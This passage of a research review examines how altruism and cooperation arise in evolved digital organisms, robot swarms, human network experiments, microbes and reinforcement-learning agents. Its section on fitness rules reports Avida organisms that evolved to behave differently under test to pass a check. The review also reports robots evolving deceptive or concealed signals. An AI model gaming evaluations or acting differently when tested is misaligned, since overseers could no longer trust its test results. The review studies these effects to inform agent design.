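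Johnson and colleagues also cite one of the few tests of what happens when a population grows. In 2009, Beckmann and McKinley evolved organisms that stopped reproducing when their surroundings became crowded, and these organisms could still do so in populations up to 400 times larger than the one they had evolved in. This restraint is a modest kind of cooperation, and population size may hardly affect an organism that responds only to its neighbours. A larger population would be a much harder test of help that depends on knowing who everyone is.

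### Kin-cheaters and the aim of altruism

An organism that helps its relatives can lose out to a relative that helps less. Goings and her co-authors called such organisms kin-cheaters. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010), in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, use a thought experiment to explain why kin-cheaters need not destroy altruism:

1. A mutant gives less than the rest of its family. Its closest relatives still treat it as kin and give to it, so it receives more than it gives and its descendants replace them.
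2. The kin-cheaters now have only one another as close kin, and none of them gives much.
3. A more distant branch of the family, whose members still give generously to each other, outcompetes them.

The argument depends on new families without cheaters continuing to form.

In experiments by Clune and colleagues, organisms on a grid of 3,600 cells could give up 5 units of energy so that a neighbour gained 50. Energy let an organism run its program faster. Each organism could make up to 100 gifts. The researchers supplied several instructions for giving, each with a different rule for choosing the recipient, and let the instructions compete. They ran each experiment 50 times.

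| Ways of choosing a recipient | Result |
|---|---|
| Parent or offspring, or any neighbour at random | Nearly 100 gifts per organism to kin; selection against random gifts |
| The same, plus neighbours with a genome at least about 85% similar | About 90 gifts by similarity, fewer than 10 by kinship |
| The same, plus neighbours that make at least one gift of the new kind | Similarity still won |
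| As above, but the recipient must make 100 gifts of the new kind | The new kind won |
| As above, but the recipient must make exactly as many gifts as the giver | The new kind won, with nearly 100 gifts per organism |

Random gifts failed even though each gave the recipient ten times what the donor lost and organisms had only eight neighbours. Under death-birth updating, the network rule would have favoured helping, because this ratio of ten exceeds the number of neighbours. But an Avida organism reproduces first and its offspring then takes over a nearby cell, which is closer to birth-death updating, under which a network does not favour cooperation. Organisms in this study also mated with random members of the population, which made neighbours less alike. Both the update order and the random mating probably contributed to the failure.

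The instructions in the last three rows are versions of what biologists call a green beard, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. This should be the most accurate way to choose whom to help, because it picks out other carriers of the same gene directly. The first version failed because giving once qualified an organism for as much help as giving fifty times, so selection favoured giving once.

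To confirm this, Clune and colleagues set the entry requirement at 1, 25, 50 and 100 gifts. In each case the average number of gifts rose to about the required number and went no further. A developer who advances AI agents to the next round of training if they pass a fixed test of generosity could get the same result.

The last version in the table removes the problem by matching organisms that give equally often. Giving stayed near the maximum for thousands of generations, and the method also worked when the program placed offspring at random on the grid. Givers and recipients differed by about 53 changes in a genome of 100 instructions, compared with 14 when organisms chose by kinship, so help reached organisms that were not close relatives. But an organism that gave less than the others received nothing, whatever caused it to give less.

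Unlike the agents in the tag model, these organisms could stop helping others by losing the instruction to help, which makes the result considerably stronger. Its weakness is that the researchers built in recognition, so organisms did not have to work out who was kin or who was generous. The program also prevented them from faking either trait, which is why ozb's claim that genuine altruism is hard to fake held in these experiments.

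### Hamilton's rule in foraging robots

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) provides the strongest positive result from evolved agents. The study simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A neural network with 33 connections controlled each robot, and one of its outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it. A robot that kept the reward received *c*. If it shared, it received nothing and the other seven divided *b*.

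Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. Robots reproduced in proportion to their rewards, and the new robots formed new groups. Waibel and colleagues set relatedness by cloning. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, for example, a robot's groupmate is its clone three-quarters of the time on average, so *r* is about 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, with five ratios of *c* to *b*, starting at 0.01, and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 500 populations.

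Hamilton's rule correctly predicted the outcome of every combination. Robots at first shared about half of their items because their networks were random. Sharing rose to a high level where *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and fell almost to zero where *r* was smaller. Where the two were equal, average sharing stayed close to half, but individual populations diverged, with more than ten times the variance of the other combinations.

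The evolved robots that Waibel and colleagues studied were a real test of Hamilton's rule because they violated several assumptions behind its usual derivations, which treat mutations as having small effects that add up. Over 40% of the single, medium-sized mutations the researchers made changed foraging performance by more than a quarter. In nearly 60% of cases, the effect of one mutation depended on whether the robot also carried another.

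The experiment still assumed that the benefits of sharing simply added up and that robots could neither recognize one another nor remember past meetings. The program also formed new groups each generation, so free-riders could not change how often relatives met. The experiment therefore shows that altruism depends on assortment even in agents with complex genetics, but it does not show that assortment would persist if the program did not enforce it. All groups had eight members, so the experiment did not test larger groups.

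The controllers evolved entirely in a physics simulation. The team had already shown that controllers evolved this way behave similarly in real robots. That is a useful check on the simulated physics, but moving a controller into a real robot with the same task is a much easier test than giving it new partners or rewards.

The result agrees with the team's earlier work. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes groups of ten robots that could push small tokens, which rewarded only the robot that pushed them, or large tokens, which took at least two robots to move and rewarded the whole group. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that related robots evolved to push the large tokens at the expense of their own rewards, while unrelated robots pushed the small ones.

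Relatedness can also arise without cloning. Some robot swarms learn by passing information to one another, and *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* notes that such robots can reduce their own chances of survival to help those they share information with. Imitation has the same effect in the grid models, with the same limit on who gets help.

Reciprocity has evolved much less readily in robots than in the repeated games. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, populations of 100 robots interacted in pairs and evolved for 500 generations. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help. Robots paired with unrelated partners helped less than they would have by accident if they couldn't see their partner, so they were actively avoiding helping. Reciprocity never arose by itself, although it persisted once the researchers introduced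 it.

A likely reason is that a robot has to evolve the abilities to notice help, remember it and respond to it before it can reciprocate, and each is of little use without the others. In most game simulations, by contrast, a single mutation can turn a defector into a tit-for-tat player. The frequent recoveries of cooperation in those simulations may therefore depend heavily on how the modeller encoded the strategies.

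### Robots that conceal or falsify information

Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri, Laurent Keller and a colleague also studied communication, in an experiment published in 2007. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes how small colonies of robots searched for food in an arena that also contained poison, which looked the same as the food. The robots could produce light that others could see, but the task did not particularly encourage them to communicate.

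Useful signals evolved readily when the members of a colony were closely related and when selection acted on whole colonies. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved deceptive signals, and colonies did worse as a result. *After 150 years of watching*, a review of research on animal behaviour, cites this as evidence that behaviour that works as deception needs very little complexity. Selection favoured networks whose signals sent competitors the wrong way, and nothing suggests that the robots intended to mislead anyone.

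In a 2009 experiment, Mitri, Floreano and Keller found that robots also evolved to withhold information. At first the robots gave off light at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the brightest part of the arena showed newcomers where the food was. Since the robots competed for food, selection favoured those that gave off less light near it.

The robots never stopped emitting light entirely. As the light became less informative, hiding it brought less advantage, and mutation kept some robots shining. Fading selection pressure also weakened the metanorm once defections became rare, but here it preserved a little honest signaling.

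Concealment is harder to detect than a refusal to share food. A robot that keeps its light off near food does nothing that an observer would count as harmful, and it may forage well. Measuring altruism in a simulated world therefore requires checking what agents fail to communicate, as well as counting helpful and harmful acts.

### Satisfying the letter of a fitness rule

Selection can also favor agents that score well on the experimenter's measurements without doing what the experimenter intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and many other researchers, contains numerous examples. In one, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed, hoping they would evolve to walk or crawl. Some evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which moved them quickly enough to score well.

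A case from Avida is more worrying for tests of altruism. Charles Ofria wanted to study mutations without letting organisms evolve to reproduce faster. The system tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

The test always supplied the same input numbers, and organisms had evolved not to reproduce when they received them. They therefore passed the test, then reproduced quickly once back in the population. Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment. Organisms evolved to use the randomness, performing the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so some passed by luck. He finally solved the problem by monitoring reproduction in the main population and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

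These organisms were short programs with no awareness of being tested. They behaved differently under test because, over many generations, selection favored programs that responded to detectable differences between the test and their usual environment. Cannell's simboxes guard against one version of this problem by hiding the judges' scores from the agents, but that would not have helped Ofria, whose organisms never saw a score. If designers repeatedly discard the agents that fail a test, the survivors may include some that behave well only during the test.

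Before an organism entered the population, Clune and colleagues also tested in a separate environment whether it used its green-beard instruction. Organisms could have evolved to give during the test and stop afterwards, but the large number of gifts in the final populations suggests that they did not.

### Neural agents without a fitness rule

Some simulations, such as Tierra, have no explicit fitness rule. Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have taken this approach with much larger populations of agents controlled by neural networks. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes worlds with up to tens of thousands of agents, including one with 10,000 agents on a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 cells. Agents must find food and water, avoid hazards and reproduce. They receive no reward and do not learn during their lives, so the population changes only through mutation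 and survival.

The team varied what agents could sense and how large their world was. Where food was far from water, agents with an internal compass evolved to travel back and forth between them. In small worlds the outcome was unpredictable, and useful behaviour could appear and then vanish because of early accidents or mutations that proved harmful later. Larger worlds were more stable. If the same is true of altruism, a single run in a small world would be weak evidence of whether a design reliably produces it.

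The article describes agents that evolved to attack their rivals and take contested resources, but none that evolved to help. This is weak evidence against evolved altruism, because the study was about foraging and sensing and was not designed to encourage helping. It does show that a large world and pressure to survive can produce capable agents without making them altruistic. Without a fitness rule, a designer who wants altruism has no reward to adjust, and can only change the conditions of life, such as who lives near whom and who competes with whom, and see what evolves.

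## Experiments with people and microbes that check the simulations

In a simulation, the programmer decides how behaviour spreads. Agents in the network models usually copy a neighbour that scored well. People don't have to follow that rule, so experiments that put volunteers in the agents' places can show which results depended on it. Microbes provide a different check because, although they spread by reproducing, much as the models assume, they can exploit one another in ways the models leave out.

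### People on grids and networks

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) recreated Nowak and May's grid with human players in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*. They placed 169 students from a campus near Madrid on a virtual 13 × 13 grid whose edges wrapped around. In each round, every player chose one colour to cooperate or another to defect, and the choice applied to all eight neighbours. Two cooperators got 7 cents each, a defector facing a cooperator got 10 cents, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. Players then saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

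The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 rounds in which the program kept shuffling everyone's position, then 58 more with fixed neighbours. Cooperation began above 50% and fell to about 20% over about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% during the shuffled rounds, restarted at 32% when neighbours were fixed again, and soon fell back. In Nowak and May's simulation, run with the same grid size and payoffs, cooperation ended at either zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting arrangement.

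Models had suggested that cooperation would do especially well on networks where a few members have many connections. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports a test of this with 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools. Of these, 625 students played on a grid where each had four neighbours, and the other 604 played on a network where each had between 2 and 16. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the Madrid experiment. On both networks, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30%, along almost the same curve.

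In both experiments the same people played the fixed and shuffled rounds, so experience from the first set may have affected how they played the second. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) avoided this in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* by using separate groups. They divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16, each on a small grid where every player had four neighbours. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, and ten got new ones every round. Cooperation started at about 70% in both conditions and declined at about the same rate.

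### How people decided what to do

Traulsen and colleagues also compared each choice with the rule that Nowak and May's agents followed, which was to copy the best scorer nearby. At the start, 62% of choices fitted this rule, but random choices would fit it half the time. In the model that best matched the data, players at first chose at random about 76% of the time and copied the best scorer the rest of the time.

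The random choices became rarer as the game went on, but they did the most harm inside clusters of cooperators, which have to be stable for cooperation to last in the models. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours has nobody to copy defection from, yet players in this position defected 28% of the time (there were only 45 such cases). Clusters can't last if their members defect at anything like that rate. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who made this many random choices, cooperation was almost the same with fixed and shuffled neighbours, as it was in the experiment.

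Some of these choices may not have been random. Grujić and colleagues found that most of their players responded to how many neighbours had just cooperated, but in a way that depended on their own last move. Players who had cooperated were more likely than not to do so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had defected rarely returned to cooperation, and were slightly less likely to return when more of their neighbours were cooperating. The researchers called this "moody" conditional cooperation. In the last part of the experiment, 91 of the 169 students played this way, 69 always or mostly defected, and only 9 always or mostly cooperated.

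More than 70% of the Madrid students' choices also fitted the rule of copying the best-scoring neighbour. But about as many choices fitted the rule when the researchers randomly rearranged the players' positions in the data, which made real copying impossible. No student mentioned copying the best-scoring neighbour in the questionnaire afterwards.

This explains why the networks made so little difference. Moody players ignore scores, so a successful cluster of cooperators has no way to spread. In the high school experiment, players could see their neighbours' earnings on the screen, but those earnings did not help predict what a player would do next. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) had predicted this outcome with a model. When the simulated players followed the moody behaviour seen in Madrid, the shape of the network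 stopped mattering.

The moodiness may come from people learning from their own results. In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated players judge each action by whether it left them satisfied, and their behaviour is also insensitive to the network. Learning this way is closer to how AI researchers train agents than copying is, which is a reason to be careful about applying the network models to trained agents.

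### Fixed networks that did sustain cooperation

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, replied that most of the failed experiments had used networks on which theory did not predict cooperation. Under the network rule, *b*/*c* has to exceed *k*, the number of neighbours. For payoffs that don't divide neatly into a benefit and a cost, the equivalent of *b*/*c* is

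(*T* + *R* − *S* − *P*) / (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*),

where *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. In the Madrid experiment this gives (10 + 7) / (10 − 7), or about 5.7, which is well short of the eight neighbours each student had.

Rand and colleagues arranged people in a ring. In a laboratory experiment with 109 participants, each had one neighbour on either side and the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating (*b*/*c*) was 6. Cooperation held steady for 50 rounds when neighbours stayed the same, and declined when the program shuffled them. They then ran an online experiment with 1,163 people, testing every combination of 2, 4 or 6 neighbours (*k*) with a *b*/*c* of 2, 4 or 6. Where *b*/*c* was greater than *k*, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the 15 rounds, cooperators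 formed clusters, and defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators. In the other combinations, cooperation kept falling.

| Experiment | People | *b*/*c* or equivalent | Neighbours | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 240 | 3 | 4 | Fell from 70% |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 5.7 | 8 | Fell from above 50% to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 1,229 | 5.7 | 4, or about 3 on average | Fell from about 60% to about 30% |
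| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 109, some with shuffled neighbours | 6 | 2 | Steady |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 1,163, some with shuffled neighbours | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | Steady only where *b*/*c* > *k* |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 144 | 5 | 4 | Fell from about 50% to about 30% |

The high school experiment met the condition, but cooperation still fell. Rand and colleagues pointed out that it included only one run on each network, and suggested that teenagers may experiment more than adults. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, make the fall in cooperation harder to dismiss. They ran nine groups of 16 people, mostly university students, for 50 rounds. They chose payoffs that met the condition and expected cooperation of 45% to 60%, but it dropped to about 30% after roughly ten rounds. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

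However, a ratio of 5 with four neighbours is very close to the threshold. Even in the online groups that met the condition, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1% of the time. Rand and colleagues calculated that with this much spontaneous switching, *b*/*c* would have to exceed 4.99 for four neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts therefore had almost no margin, and slightly more spontaneous switching would be enough to explain their result. The high school students had a slightly larger margin. I think the condition probably has some bearing on how people behave, but a designer would be unwise to rely on it unless the benefit is far above the threshold.

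The network rule may also work for a reason unrelated to the original theory. A cooperator on the ring loses *ck* points and gets *b* from each neighbour that cooperates, so one cooperating neighbour is enough for it to come out ahead when *b*/*c* > *k*. With a ratio of 6 and two neighbours, the cooperator gives up 2 points and gets back 6 from a single cooperating neighbour, whereas with a ratio of 2 and four neighbours it gives up 4 and gets back only 2. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may keep cooperating as long as they don't end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated, in which case they would follow the network rule without copying anyone.

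People do copy their neighbours to some extent. Grujić and Lenaerts showed 80 of their participants what the neighbours had earned and hid this from the other 64. Those who could see the earnings were more likely to switch when a neighbour had done much better. Because these neighbours were usually defectors, seeing the earnings slightly reduced cooperation.

*Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that combines copying with trial and error to try to reconcile the experiments. An agent sometimes tries the opposite strategy for a while and keeps it if the results are better. Short trials favour defection, because defecting immediately saves the agent the cost of cooperating. In longer trials neighbours have time to copy the agent, so a cooperator ends up with more cooperators around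 it. The model can produce declining or stable cooperation, depending on how far ahead agents look. This makes it hard to refute, and Hou and colleagues compare it only with broad patterns in the data. They also say that the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues met the condition *b*/*c* > *k*, but it did not, because *b*/*c* was 3 and each player had four neighbours.

### Choosing partners

In all the network experiments so far, a player made one choice for all neighbours, so they could not stop cooperating with a defector without also doing so with cooperators. Boyd and Richerson had identified this weakness of group reciprocity. Letting people choose their partners removes the weakness, because they can drop a defector and keep their other partners.

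In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011), Rand, Arbesman and Christakis found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their connections often. Participants tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators. When they could change links only occasionally, cooperation failed, much as it did on fixed networks. The benefit was only twice the cost and people had about three neighbours on average, so partner choice sustained cooperation where the network rule would not have predicted it. The results agreed with earlier evolutionary models of changing networks.

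The freedom to move did not by itself raise cooperation in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, where players could move around a grid but could not pick their partners directly.

Partner choice also gives people a selfish reason to cooperate. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports that on fairly fixed networks, both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours. When connections changed more freely, selfishness still spread, but people were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, perhaps to attract better partners. Such experiments therefore provide good evidence about cooperation, but not about whether its motives are altruistic. The early experiments also involved groups of about 20 people or fewer, so they don't show how well partner choice works among thousands.

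### People who punish cooperators

Punishment also lets people single out a free-rider. In Axelrod's model of norms, no agent could punish another for cooperating. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, found that people do punish cooperators. The study ran the same public goods game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities around the world.

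Players in groups of four received 20 tokens each per round. Every token a player contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so contributing everything left a player 12 tokens worse off than contributing nothing. Players then saw what the others had contributed and could spend tokens to punish them. Each token spent took three from its target, so four were enough to cancel the gain from free-riding.

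People in some cities punished almost nobody except low contributors, while people in others punished high contributors just as much. In some places this cancelled the improvement in cooperation that punishment brought elsewhere. Punishment of high contributors, which Herrmann and his co-authors called antisocial punishment, was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

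The direction of cause between antisocial punishment and cooperation is uncertain. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, a 2024 experiment, varied how many people cooperated and found that antisocial punishment became more common when cooperation was high. Across countries, antisocial punishment is often more common where cooperation is low, possibly because it destroys cooperation.

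Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, found the same damage to cooperation in southern Europe, using a standard public goods game. But punishment worked well there in a second game, in which the group's result depended on its lowest contribution.

Conditions within the experiment matter as well:

- In *The cost of noise*, making the effects of punishment unpredictable led people to spend more on it. Antisocial punishment rose and cooperation did not improve.
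- Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, had participants memorize numbers while they played. Longer numbers made them more likely to punish cooperators, and no more or less likely to punish free-riders.

A model without antisocial punishment has a fault similar to that of the tag model, whose agents could not refuse to help an identical partner. Both leave out an act that would have damaged cooperation. Boyd and Richerson's mathematics allowed for punishment of any behaviour, so researchers had some theoretical reason to expect antisocial punishment. Anyone who trains agents in a world with punishment should let them punish helpers too and see whether they do.

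### Cheating in microbes

Grujić and colleagues noted that Nowak and May's model might still describe bacteria. A microbial strain becomes more common only by growing faster, since microbes don't decide whom to copy. Experiments on them therefore test the theory of selection without the complication of human learning.

Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling tested Hamilton's rule in this way in 2004. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules that collect iron, which it needs to grow. Making them takes energy that a cell could otherwise use to grow, and any cell nearby can use the iron. The researchers grew normal bacteria together with a mutant strain that didn't make the molecules. They varied relatedness by starting each culture from either one strain or a mixture. They also varied the scale of competition by either pooling all the cultures before starting the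 next round or letting each culture contribute equally to it.

Producers did better when relatedness was high, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Their advantage was smaller when each culture contributed equally, because a culture full of producers then contributed no more than the others, however well it grew. The same effect occurred in Boyd and colleagues' model of foragers, and here it occurred in real organisms, without the model's simplifications.

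In yeast, cheats and cooperators can persist together. Most strains release an enzyme, invertase, that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars outside the cell. Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden showed in 2009 that a producer keeps only about 1% of the simpler sugar it makes, and the rest drifts away to other cells. That 1% helps a producer when producers are rare and simple sugar is scarce, but is almost no help when all the other cells are producing. Populations therefore settled at the same mixture whether they began with many producers or few. This is the snowdrift game, in which an individual does better by cooperating when nobody else does, so the yeast are weaker evidence for altruism than the iron-collecting bacteria.

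A mixture can even be better for the whole population. *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010) reports that about a tenth of yeast strains don't make invertase. In the experiments in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010), populations with some non-producing strains could outperform populations made up only of producers. This can't happen in the simple public goods game, because each contribution adds the same amount however many others contribute.

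Population density affects how well free-riders do, separately from their share of the population. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) describes yeast cells that form clumps, which sink faster than single cells. Some single cells free-ride by attaching to the clumps and sinking with them without helping to form them. These free-riders did well in dense populations, where they met clumps often, and poorly in sparse ones. A simulated population that resists free-riders at one density may therefore be vulnerable to the same share of them at another.

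When cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starve, they gather into mounds in which some become tough spores and many others die. In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer put mixtures of normal bacteria and cheater strains through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. The cheaters made few or no spores alone but more than their share when mixed with normal bacteria. Some cheaters remained common with little effect on the population. Others became so common that too few cells were left to build the mounds, and the population crashed. In some of these cases, the cheaters died out and the normal bacteria recovered, while in others the whole population died.

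In 2006, Fiegna, Velicer and two colleagues reported that a single mutation had restored a cheater line's ability to form spores by itself. The new strain, which they named Phoenix, made spores better than the original cooperators and resisted the cheaters it descended from. Cooperation returned in a different form, because the mutation did not simply undo the earlier damage. Such a recovery cannot be counted on, since it depends on the right mutation appearing before the population dies out.

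### Which predictions held in living populations

The predictions that held up best concern who interacts and competes with whom. Relatedness protected cooperation in bacteria, local competition weakened it, and partner choice sustained it in people. These conditions change how much helpers gain, so they can work under many different rules for how behaviour spreads. The prediction that a grid or a network with hubs would raise cooperation depended on agents copying high scorers, and it failed in experiments where people mostly did not copy them. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a 2021 review, likewise concludes that the effect of networks on cooperation depends on how individuals update their strategies, so networks neither help nor hinder it in general.

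None of the checks that exposed the faulty simulations would have caught this error, which can be found only by measuring how the real population learns. A second programmer could rewrite Nowak and May's model perfectly, vary the timing and replace the random numbers, and the agents would still copy their best neighbour.

Even recent models can miss important features of human play. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025), people could give up 2 points so that a partner gained 4. They did so 78.6% of the time when this was their only game, but only about 61% when they played a less rewarding game alongside it. The basic model did not predict this drop, though some versions with added human biases did. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (2025) found that a network with hubs promoted fair offers when the people who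 cared most about fairness occupied the hubs. A model that gives everyone the same preferences would miss this effect.

Simulations can still produce methods that work on people. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023) used simulated groups to train an AI planner that recommended which connections human players should make or break. Groups began at about 70% cooperation on average. After 15 rounds, cooperation had fallen to 42.8% on fixed networks and to 57% with random recommendations, but with the planner it ended at nearly 78%. The planner tended to move defectors into small, cooperative neighbourhoods rather than isolate them, and many then began to cooperate. Its method of arranging other people's connections carried over to humans playing the same kind of game it was trained on, but the experiment did not test whether an agent's own willingness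 to help would carry over too.

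## Agents trained by reinforcement learning in game worlds

Most people in the network experiments did not copy their highest-scoring neighbour, and agents trained by reinforcement learning don't either. Each agent changes in response to its own rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same world at once, typically by repeating these steps:

1. Each agent has a policy, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of every action in every situation. At first its actions are close to random.
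2. The agents play many games, and the program records their rewards.
3. For each action, the program estimates the advantage, which is how much more reward followed than the agent usually gets from that situation. Later rewards count for less, shrinking by a discount factor *γ* (say 0.9) with each step.
4. The program makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

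Suppose two untrained agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which helping takes 1 point from the helper (*c* = 1) and gives the partner 5 (*b* = 5). Each helps half the time, whatever the other has done. An agent that stops helping therefore gains half a point a round on average, and its partner helps as often as before. Training makes both agents help less until neither helps, and each gets 0 points a round instead of the 4 it would get if both always helped. Helping would earn an agent more if its partner reciprocated, but neither agent starts out reciprocating, and each learns as if the other's behavior were fixed. In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites showed that simple learning agents do end up defecting in this game.

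*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied worlds where cooperating takes a course of behaviour instead of a single move. In its Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only use is to keep a rival away from the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or where hits removed a rival for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. When training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

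Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful agents from the easy worlds against aggressive agents from the harsh ones. The scores had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, although nobody had programmed a choice between cooperating and defecting. Defecting in this game also took some skill, because the agents had to learn how to be aggressive.

### Rewards that count other agents' gains

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Suppose an agent's reward is its own points plus *λ* times its partner's points. Helping then changes its reward by *λb* − *c*, so training reinforces helping when *λb* > *c*. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, *λ* has to exceed 0.2. If *λ* is 0.5, the agent's rewards are these:

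| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 | −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 |
| Agent does not help | 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5 | 0 |

Helping brings 1.5 more reward whatever the partner does, so the dilemma has gone, at least from this agent's training.

The condition is Hamilton's rule with *λ* in place of *r*. But *r* depends on who meets whom, while a designer can set *λ* to anything. An agent with *λ* = 0.5 will learn to help strangers. Hamilton's rule still applies if the program later selects agents by their points. Among randomly paired agents, those with *λ* = 0.5 score one point less per round than those with *λ* = 0, and they will die out like the helpers in the society of 1,000.

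A free-rider can exploit such an agent even without selection. Over 100 rounds with a partner that never helps, the agent loses 100 points and the free-rider gains 500. The agent's reward for these rounds is +150, so further training reinforces the helping that the free-rider exploits.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards (*λ* = 1) in a negotiation game. These agents did well with each other, but they never retaliated when ordinary selfish learners exploited them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same with language models that divided coins. Models trained on summed rewards earned 49.9 points a round with each other. Against a selfishly trained model they earned 17.5 while it earned 50.6. Two selfish models earned 27.5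 each, so a generous model facing a selfish one would have earned more by being selfish too.

Larger groups need only a slightly larger *λ*. In the public goods game that doubles contributions, the *λ* needed equals the relatedness needed, which is 0.33 in a group of 4 and just under 0.5 in a group of 256.

Learning gets much harder as the group grows, though. With a fully shared reward, contributing one unit adds a net 1 point to the group's total, whatever the group's size. If everyone else contributes at random half the time, their choices typically move the total by about 0.9 points in a group of 4 and 8 points in a group of 256. An agent in the larger group would need about 85 times as many rounds to detect the effect of its own contribution as reliably.

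A reward with *λ* in it resembles concern for others because it counts a partner's gain whether or not the agent gets anything in return. An agent trained on that reward may still lack such concern. Training only ensures that the agent does what earned reward in the training games, and a fixed habit of asking for little when the partner values the items more could have earned just as much. To tell this habit from concern, a researcher would need to test the agent in a new game where the habit hurts the partner.

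### Evolved rewards

A designer who sets *λ* by hand also has to know how much concern each game requires. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, let evolution find the reward instead. They used two games with five players each:

- In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns nothing.
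- In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a patch that agents strip bare never recovers.

In both games an agent could also pay 1 point to fine another agent 50.

The agents changed on two timescales. On the fast one, each agent learned its policy by reinforcement learning in games of 1,000 steps. Its reward was the points it earned plus the output of a reward network, a tiny neural network that took the recent earnings of all five players as input. Learning could not alter the reward networks, but on the slow timescale they mutated, and the successful ones spread.

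The results depended on how the program matched agents and whose success it counted:

| Reward networks | How the program matched players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | At random | Almost no apples in Cleanup; about 400 in Harvest, as expected from agents that grab everything at once |
| None | Cooperative agents together | No improvement |
| One per agent | At random | No improvement in Cleanup, a moderate one in Harvest |
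| One per agent | Cooperative agents together | High totals in both games |
| One shared by all five players | At random | High totals in both games |

When each agent had its own reward network and met others at random, evolution mostly produced selfish rewards, as Hamilton's rule predicts when relatedness (*r*) is 0. Matching cooperative agents together fixed this, but the program had to supply an honest measure of cooperativeness. In Harvest, that measure was how far an agent's earnings fell below the group average, so an agent that was merely bad at finding apples would also have counted as cooperative.

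The shared reward network needed no such measure. In every game, the program gave five different policies the same reward network. It then selected policies by their own earnings and reward networks by the group's total earnings.

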